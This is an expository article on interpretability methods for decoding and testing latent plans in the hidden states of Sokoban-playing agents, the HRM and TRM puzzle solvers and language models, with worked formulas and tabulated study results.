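# Reading plans and subgoals from the hidden states of hierarchical language and reasoning models

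## What it means to read a plan from a hidden state

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate vectors called hidden states. Each is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which usually have no meaning individually. When a network solves a problem in several steps, its hidden states can hold information about what it will do later, such as the route it will take through a maze. A vector or learned code that holds such information is called a latent plan state. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have tried to recover this information from game-playing agents, puzzle solvers and language models.

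Suppose an agent is in a maze whose exit is behind a locked door. One version of the agent writes "first find the key" before it moves. Anyone who knows English can compare that sentence with the moves that follow, which may not match it, since a model can write one plan and follow another. A second version writes nothing. It carries a vector of, say, 512 numbers from step to step, and those numbers encode the same subgoal, an intermediate result that the agent works towards on the way to the exit.

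The observer of this second agent has more to do. They must guess which subgoals the agent might have, record the vector over many episodes, find a rule that maps vectors to subgoals, and change the vector to see whether the agent's moves change too. The initial guess is easy to overlook, but an observer who lists only "key" and "door" will never find a third subgoal, however good the rule is.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same difficulty for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver that carries two hidden vectors from step to step and writes no intermediate text. Researchers cannot tell from the model's score on finished puzzles how the two vectors divide the work, or whether a feature they can read plays any part in the computation.

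All of this work involves three questions. The first is presence, or whether the plan information can be recovered from the state. The second is use, or whether the model's behaviour depends on that information. The third is omission, or what the decoding misses in the state that matters for behaviour. A decoding is faithful if it matches what the state holds, predicts what happens when someone changes the state, and omits little that matters.

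### Decoding a state

The cheapest way to read an intermediate state is to pass it through the model's own final layer and see what the model would answer now. This is output-layer decoding. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every position in the text has a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix U. The result is one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Output-layer decoding applies the same operation to the state z of an earlier layer:

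prediction = softmax(U · norm(z))

This method turns one hidden state into a probability for every possible answer, with no extra training. For language models it is called the logit lens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using a 48-layer version of GPT-2 as the main example. The early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, the middle layers gave plausible guesses, and the late layers refined them. After the words "model with 175", one intermediate guess was "million", while the final layer's top choice was a comma. The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the vectors of different layers in one coordinate system. In a recursive puzzle solver, the equivalent step gives a complete draft of the solution after each pass.

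It does not always work. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers, instead of any plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it also favoured some words systematically: its average distribution differed from that of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For scale, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ from each other by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the state with a matrix A and an offset b:

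prediction = softmax(U · norm(Az + b))

Each layer gets its own A and b, trained to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. This removes most of the bias. It is also a drawback when looking for a plan, because a decoder trained to predict the final answer may miss the intermediate result that leads to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the plain logit lens does.

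Both lenses decode the next token, but a plan concerns several future steps. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that the survey also covers, measures how a small change in z would alter the final-layer states at the current position and all later ones. Averaging these derivatives over many prompts gives a matrix J, and the reading is softmax(U · norm(Jz)). A token scores high if the state tends to promote it now or later. The output is still a list of single tokens, so a concept that needs several tokens may appear only as a fragment.

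A linear probe can target any variable for which the researcher has labels. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the state z at a chosen layer and step, and attaches a label to each saved state, for example whether the agent went next to the key or to the door. A linear classifier then learns weights W and b from these pairs:

predicted subgoal = softmax(Wz + b)

With only two classes, the linear classifier reduces to one direction w in the state space, and the prediction is the sign of w·z + b. The researcher reports accuracy on states held out from training. Some studies replace the linear map with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), because a model may store a variable in a nonlinear form. However, a flexible probe can compute the answer itself. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched an algorithm of the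 researchers' choice even to a randomly initialised network.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder maps z to feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state as a sum of learned directions:

ẑ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the standard form, training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), where λ sets how strongly the method favours having few active features. The output for a given state is a short list of active features. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it most, so they guess at subgoals after training instead of before it. Other decoders use a language model to describe a state or answer questions about it in free text.

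### What a decoding score has to beat

A probe accuracy of 90% means little without a baseline. One baseline is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on the language model BERT and reached 93.5% for named-entity tags and 76.0% for dependency labels, which mark the grammatical role of a word. The majority-class rates were 86.1% and 11.4%, so the probes beat the baseline by 7.4 points on named-entity tags and 64.6 points on dependency labels.

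Another baseline is a probe on the raw input. A puzzle's solution follows from the puzzle, so a strong enough probe could in principle find the solution in the input without the model. If a probe on the input does as well as a probe on the hidden state, the hidden state has added nothing that this kind of probe can detect. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from speech models. An earlier study compared a syntax probe on the model's states with the same probe on a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. The comparison suggested that word identity might account for the syntax that seemed to be in the states.

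Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much a probe relies on memorisation. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. Because these tags are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what the states encode, because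 the MLP is better at memorising arbitrary tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that this control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag, is unlike natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can do no better than memorise the tag for each word. The objection seems right as far as it goes. It suggests that a control task should copy the shortcut a probe is most likely to use, which for plans is time. If the agent always fetches the key before it opens the door, a probe can decode the subgoal very well from the step number alone.

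*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to this problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will give the right result. States from early in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If a plan probe passed the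 same test, its success would be hard to explain by position alone.

### Changing a state

Scores of this kind don't measure whether the model uses the information, because a state can carry information that no later computation uses, such as a leftover from earlier processing. To test whether the model depends on the information, researchers stop the model partway, alter z, let the computation continue, and compare the output with that of the unaltered run.

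The most targeted intervention removes the direction that a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then z·w is the amount of z that lies along it, and the new state is

z′ = z − (z·w)w

Since z′·w = 0, the probe now gives the same output for every input, while everything at right angles to w is unchanged. Rodrigues and Kang apply this formula to HRM. One removal may not be enough, because a new probe can often find the same information along another direction. Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats the majority rate by more than about a point.

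Any damage to a hidden state can hurt a model, whatever information is lost, so the standard safeguard is a random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. In a 512-dimensional space, one random direction carries on average 1/512 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.2%, so if removing a single probe direction does no more harm than removing a random one, it has had almost no effect. The control also matters when many directions are removed, because removing that many random ones can itself do considerable harm. The table gives some of Elazar and colleagues' results for BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

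| Property | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

There is strong evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, since removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 87 points, but the random control causes nearly the same drop because both remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, leaving little of the state. A probe finds phrase boundaries with 85% accuracy, far above the majority rate, yet removing them does not hurt word prediction at all. That result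 depends on the setting, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly below the random control at 57.5%.

Elazar and colleagues also check whether removing a property takes away other information correlated with it. They give the true labels back to the model as extra input and retrain its last step. Word prediction recovers fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which suggests that removing the dependency labels also destroyed other information.

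Whole-state ablation is less precise because it replaces the entire vector with zeros, the average state over many inputs, or noise. If performance collapses, the model depended on something in the vector, but the experiment doesn't identify what. An all-zero vector may also be so unlike the states the later layers received in training that they fail for that reason alone.

Activation patching puts another real state in place of the original. The researcher runs the model on input A and saves the state, runs it on input B, and at the same point overwrites B's state with A's. If the agent in maze B now heads for the place where the key was in maze A, the state carried that subgoal and the model acted on it. The donor state can also come from another step of the same run. To test one probe direction instead of the whole state, the researcher copies only the component along w:

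z′ = z(B) + ((z(A) − z(B))·w) w

Barez and colleagues measure a patch's success by the recovered share, (M(patched) − M(B)) / (M(A) − M(B)), where M is some score of the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain move. A value of 1 means that the patch carried over the whole difference between runs A and B. The ratio becomes erratic when the two runs produce nearly the same behaviour, because the denominator is then close to zero.

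Steering adds a chosen direction v to the state with a chosen strength α:

z′ = z + αv

Steering adds a direction v, scaled by α, to the hidden state and measures how behaviour changes with α. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE, or the average difference between states with and without a certain subgoal. A steep curve of behaviour against α shows that the direction can control the model. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on v, because a large α produces states that never arise in normal operation, and the model may respond to v only in those states.

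With an SAE, a researcher can subtract the individual features being tested, z′ = z − Σ fᵢdᵢ. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Decodability is Not Causality* to test whether a working probe and the model it reads depend on the same features. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers to true-or-false questions, took a published probe for truth, and split the states into 16,384 SAE features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would move the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features found only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The outputs stayed valid throughout, so the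 model had not simply broken down. On held-out statements the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. The features most aligned with a probe therefore have some influence on behaviour, but much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

### A state with two coordinates

A toy model shows that part of a hidden state can carry information about the subgoal that the agent doesn't use to choose its action. Suppose the agent's whole state is a pair of numbers, z = (z₁, z₂). Both are +1 when its subgoal is the key and −1 when its subgoal is the door. The agent goes for the key if its action value is +1 and for the door if it is −1. In model A, the action value is the sign of z₂, and z₁ has no effect. In model B, the action value is the sign of z₁ + z₂.

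A probe on z₁ is right every time in both models. The table shows what each intervention does to an agent whose subgoal is the key.

| Intervention | New state | Action in model A | Action in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, +1) | key | key |
| Remove z₁ | (0, +1) | key | key |
| Remove z₂ | (+1, 0) | undecided | key |
| Remove both | (0, 0) | undecided | undecided |
| Patch z₁ from a "door" run | (−1, +1) | key | undecided |
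| Steer z₁ by −3 | (−2, +1) | key | door |

Removing z₁, which is the formula above with w = (1, 0), changes neither agent's action. In model A this result is correct, because nothing depends on z₁. The perfect probe was reading an idle copy, so accurate decoding does not show that the model uses what was decoded. In model B the same result is misleading. The action depends on z₁ as much as on z₂, but either one is enough to determine it, so removing only z₁ has no effect even though the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about amnesic probing, because a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour.

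The models differ in the remaining rows. Removing z₁ and z₂ together exposes the redundancy in model B, and a push on z₁ strong enough to outweigh z₂ reverses that agent's choice but not the other's. Removing z₁ alone lowers the sum in model B from 2 to 1, which halves the agent's margin without changing its choice. Final actions alone don't show this change, so it helps to record probabilities as well, as Elazar and colleagues do.

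The choice of probe also matters. A probe trained on both coordinates, with the usual penalty on large weights, learns w = (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction turns (+1, +1) into (0, 0) and leaves both agents undecided. One might then conclude that model A uses the direction the probe found, even though half of that direction is the idle coordinate. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues decomposed seems to be a large-scale case of this mixture.

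Real networks contain many idle copies, which a probe can read but the network does not use. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, that reaches an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, although the effect of the matching intervention is concentrated around layer 5. Probe accuracy therefore gave no reason to choose one layer over another.

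### Measuring what a reading misses

Suppose a probe distinguishes "key" from "door" perfectly and patching confirms that the agent acts on the difference. The probe's accuracy still doesn't show whether the hidden state also contains the route to the key, a fallback in case that route is blocked, or a subgoal that nobody thought to label.

One way to measure what a reading omits is to rebuild the hidden state z from the reading and compare the result with the original. If ẑ is the rebuilt state, the unexplained variance is the average of ‖z − ẑ‖² divided by the average squared distance of z from its mean. SAEs supply ẑ directly, but ordinary probes only map states to labels. Shen and colleagues therefore use an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from a list of named features. They then drop one group of features at a time and record how much the unexplained variance rises. This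 puts features on a common scale, which decoding cannot do. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, decoding probes recover the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we can't tell from these accuracies which one shapes the state more. Shen and colleagues note that the encoding probe is only observational, so it does not test whether the model uses a feature.

Other measures are based on the model's behaviour. Loss recovery replaces z with ẑ in the model and measures how much of the original performance survives, with 0 for a fully ablated state and 1 for the original. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score, the share of performance lost when a component is ablated, and a sufficiency score, the share that remains when everything except that component is ablated. In toy model B, each coordinate has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, which shows that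 the coordinates are redundant.

When variance and behaviour give different results, behaviour is the better guide to a plan. Much of a state's variance may come from things like the layout of the walls, which a reading of the subgoal can ignore. It is more dangerous to miss features that add little variance but strongly affect behaviour. In the Gemma experiment, the shared features whose removal flipped so many answers accounted for only 5.7% of the state vector's length on average, so a reconstruction that missed only those features would still have scored very well on variance.

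## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read and changed

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Hard levels require the player to work out the pushes in advance, so a network that plays well may have a plan in its hidden state.

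The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is such a network. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many levels and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it earns. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure, which a conventional planning program combines. At every move it receives the current board and outputs a step up, down, left or right.

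The main version in these studies has three layers. Each layer keeps a hidden state shaped like the board, with 32 numbers (channels) for every square. Each update mixes the numbers at a square with those of its immediate neighbours, and a separate connection passes a summary of the whole grid to every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The state carries over to the next move, so the network can work on one plan throughout a level.

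DRC agents solve more levels when they are made to stand still for the first few moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%. The improvement may reflect planning, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation.

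### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in an agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels, each an 8×8 board with four boxes. They guessed that the agent might plan with two variables for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go. Each variable has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers labelled each square with these values by checking what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

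The smaller probe, called 1×1, takes the 32 numbers at one square and computes a score for each of the five values, which needs 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. The 3×3 probe also takes the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the same two probes on the raw board as a baseline.

Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any of the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. The table gives the average F1 score over the five values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

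| Variable and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next arrival, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 baseline for box pushes scores 0.96 on "never" and 0 on up, down and left, while the probes on the hidden state score at least 0.80 on every value. Adding the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but improves the hidden-state probes much less, so most of the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

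The baseline is limited because it uses only one or nine squares of the board, while the hidden state at a square has already received information from far away. The comparison shows that the plan is not in those squares, but it doesn't show how much of the plan a strong decoder could work out from the whole board.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of upcoming actions. They trained linear probes with 10,240 parameters on a layer's entire state to predict the action 1 to 10 moves ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent apparently stores its plan instead as a map of the board with directions marked on it.

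The map changes as the network computes. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves in 1,000 episodes and decoded the state at each of the 15 ticks. The F1 score rose over the ticks at every layer. In individual levels, they saw arrows extend forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Sometimes the decoded route first led through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it, and a few ticks later the arrows followed a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route, but removing a wall to open a shortcut moved the arrows only in some levels. These are selected examples, mostly from levels built for the purpose, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs.

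A further experiment links this growth to behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box next to a target at the entrance. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can no longer solve the level. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two steps to reach that rate at length 10 and three at length 14. A search that spreads backward from the far end, a few squares per tick, would produce this pattern.

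### Writing a different plan

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues changed it by steering the hidden state at chosen squares with the 1×1 probe's vector for a value, such as "up". They used two sets of 200 handcrafted levels, each level with a short and a long solution. In one set the agent chooses between two paths to the area with the boxes, and in the other between two routes for a box. Without intervention, it takes the short option. The researchers steered squares along the short option toward "never" at every move, and steered the start of the long option toward a direction until the agent had followed it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar length as the control.

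| What the researchers wrote | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between draws. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. The box result at layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, with a success rate of 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

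Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disturbance. By default, the agent solved none of 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap. Writing a step into the corridor, or a push that moves the near box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed. At layer 2, writing the agent's step worked very well, but writing the box push did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box push worked better than the step.

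Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of where interventions would work. The 1×1 box probe is most accurate at layer 2, but box interventions succeed most often at layer 3. Bush and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, where the box probe was somewhat more accurate at layer 8 but interventions worked much better at layer 6. They also found a mismatch in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. Interventions worked very well at its first layer, although the probes were more accurate in later layers.

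### Accuracy and control on hard levels

In handcrafted levels the agent has only one important choice to make, and the researchers know where it is. Taufeeque and colleagues worked on the same question at about the same time, but ran their tests on hard levels from the standard Sokoban collection. Their probes read all three layers together. They also made the intervention more precise. Where p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, they change the hidden state h by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

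h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. They report that on hard levels they needed this method to see any causal effect.

They measured success in two ways. The average effect is the share of interventions after which the agent does what the intervention specified. For the best-case effect, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed at least one without getting a box stuck in an obvious way. All figures are percentages.

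| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The linear next-box probe reads the closest thing to a subgoal in the table, "deal with this box next". It is fairly accurate, slightly more so than the agent-direction probe, but writing along it changes the agent's choice only about one time in twenty. The researchers can read and rewrite detailed routes for the boxes much better than the order of the subgoals.

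Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent often ignored a written push that would trap a box. That explanation is plausible, but the best-case figures don't confirm it, because the higher scores may come mostly from having three tries. Three independent tries at 49.3% each would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, and three at 7.1% would do so in 20%. The measured values are close to these figures.

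The weak result for the agent's own direction seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who steered the agent's path more reliably than the boxes. Much of the difference probably comes from the levels. When the agent is pushing a box, the box largely determines where the agent has to be, but in the handcrafted path levels the agent chooses where to walk before it pushes anything. Bush and colleagues also intervened on the whole short path, while Taufeeque and colleagues intervened only on the current square of the agent, box or target.

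That second difference may also explain what happens when an intervention ends. If the agent has two equally good options, Taufeeque and colleagues can lock it into either. If they write a worse plan and then stop enforcing it, the agent usually forms a better plan and follows it. They suggest this happens because the rest of the state still contradicts the edited square. The network also receives the board as input again at every move, and what it recomputes from the board can counteract a single edit.

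The decoded plan also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues compared these moments with others at the same point in different episodes. The box plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the other moments, and it then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent appears to walk in circles to gain time when its plan is still poor.

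### The circuit that builds the plan

A probe can show that information is present, but not how the network produced it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study, 32 in each layer. Many can be read without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The researchers labelled 20 channels for box movement, 10 for agent movement and 29 for combinations of directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the immediate next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

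They then erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier computation, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels clearly carry most of the plan, but the labels miss something that matters, since erasing the channels that supposedly hold no long-term plan still lowered the solve rate.

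Writing directly to the box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe, though the margins of error overlap. The gain was much larger for agent movement, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to their also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not drive the agent. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed in Gemma had the same fault.

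The weights between the path channels show how the network draws its map. Suppose a box has to travel down and to the right to reach a target. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to the box and next to the target.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker ones let a path turn.
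3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. The same kernels carry these values back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two routes remain, such as down-then-right and right-then-down, their channels suppress each other at the box's square until the stronger one wins.

In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible after the first tick, and the network chose one during the next move. When the researchers set the suppressing weights to zero, both routes stayed active. They also made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, which let the network hold longer paths and solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same kinds of kernel.

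This partly answers whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues compared its method to a search from both ends. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that there was no explicit search, because it found no sign that the network computed a value for each competing plan. The circuit holds competing partial routes and selects among them, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 points. The circuit tends to select short routes because they connect box and target sooner. This preference is in the weights, so a perfect reading of the hidden state at one moment would not reveal it.

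The circuit also shows that the probe labels are incomplete. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to the short-term ones once the first box has passed. Bush and colleagues' labels record only the next push from each square, so their probe cannot identify the later push.

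### Why reading works so well here

The researchers knew where to look for the plan because the hidden state has the same layout as the board, and its updates act on neighbouring squares just as moves in the game do. They could therefore read what the agent will do at a square from the numbers at that square. There were few possible answers, since a box can leave a square in only four directions. The labels needed no manual annotation. The game is deterministic and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so the rest of the episode shows what it was going to do.

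The agent's later moves are a good way to check a probe's reading of a finished plan. The 2024 box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. This check works less well while the plan is still forming. If the agent first favours a blocked corridor and then changes course, a probe that correctly read the first plan gets a low score. Only an intervention at that early moment could show whether the reading was right.

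Much of this depends on the spatial layout of the network's states. Bush and colleagues expect their local probes to fail in networks whose states have no spatial arrangement, where a researcher would have to probe all of a layer's activations at once. Their ResNet result does not test this expectation, because that network also keeps a grid. A grid-shaped puzzle does not guarantee success either, since the probe directions that Rodrigues and Kang found in HRM failed a comparable causal test.

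All of these difficulties arise when a language model writes a proof. No known position in its hidden state corresponds to the third step of the argument, and nobody can list the possible steps in advance. The finished text is also weak evidence of the plan, since different plans could have led to the same sentences.

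## Reading HRM and TRM states through the model's own output layer

The hidden states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its simplified successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), are much easier to read than those of a language model writing a proof. Both models solve puzzles on a grid and keep vectors for every cell, so applying the output layer to those vectors gives a draft of the whole answer at any point in the computation. It is less clear whether such a draft counts as a plan.

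### How HRM computes an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, modelled HRM on the brain, where some regions work at a slower pace than others. It has two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. They describe the high-level module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the low-level module for "rapid, detailed computations". If x is the embedded puzzle, f_L and f_H are the two modules and f_O is the output layer, the model computes

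z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

answer = f_O(z_H)

In the published models, f_L runs twice, then f_H runs once, and this cycle repeats once. These six runs make up a segment. Both states contain a vector of 512 numbers for each cell. At the end of the segment, f_O turns each cell's vector in z_H into a probability for every possible symbol. HRM then starts another segment from the current states, running at most 16 segments in total.

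During training, the loss compares the decoded answer with the correct solution after every segment, and the error signal does not flow back into earlier segments. Each segment's loss therefore rewards z_H for decoding to the right answer at the end of that segment, and nothing directly rewards a state for preparing a later one.

Wang and colleagues trained separate HRM models on about 1,000 examples each of three kinds of puzzle. Their Sudokus are hard enough that a good solver program has to take back 22 guesses on average. The mazes are 30×30 cells, with shortest paths longer than 110 steps. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids, the model has to work out a transformation from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes and 40.3% of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI.

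### Pictures of the intermediate answers

To see how HRM reaches its answers, Wang and colleagues decoded a prediction at every low-level step. They did not apply the output layer directly to z_H, which stays the same while f_L is running and would have given the same grid each time. Instead they first ran the high-level module once more:

z̄ = f_H(z_H, z_L)

intermediate prediction = f_O(z̄)

The result is the answer HRM would give if its high-level module updated immediately. This makes the effect of each low-level step visible but the pictures harder to interpret. They combine information from both states, so they can't show which one holds the solution. f_H is also a transformer, and it may do some of the solving during the extra pass. Right after an update of z_H, the picture is one update ahead of the state it is meant to show.

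In the maze, HRM appeared to explore several paths at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine a rough solution. In Sudoku, Wang and colleagues saw a process resembling depth-first search, in which a solver guesses a digit, follows the consequences, and returns to the guess when it reaches a contradiction. On ARC-AGI, HRM changed the grid in small steps with little backtracking, which they compared to hill climbing.

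All three descriptions come from a few example runs in one figure. Wang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not count how often each pattern occurs. The patterns also have other possible explanations. For example, the output layer picks the most probable symbol for each cell separately, so if two routes have similar probabilities, the output might show parts of both even if the model is searching neither. Taufeeque and colleagues had better evidence for competing routes in the Sokoban agent, because they found the weights through which one route suppresses another and switched them off.

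If the model's solving resembles depth-first search, then after a contradiction it should return all the cells filled in since the last guess to their earlier values together, then try a different digit in the guessed cell. A digit that appears, conflicts with another and disappears is much weaker evidence of depth-first search, because a model that revises all 81 cells in parallel would also produce this pattern.

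Decoded drafts sometimes get worse before they get better. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) recorded HRM's share of correct cells after each segment. In one Sudoku, it fell from 78% after the fourth segment to 67% after the fifth, then reached 100% after the ninth. The drop is consistent with backtracking, but one can't tell from the percentage alone whether the model returned to an earlier position.

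Wang and colleagues also compared how many dimensions the two states use, and here they relied on a measurement. They collected the states from 100 Sudoku runs, computed the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions, and combined them into the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

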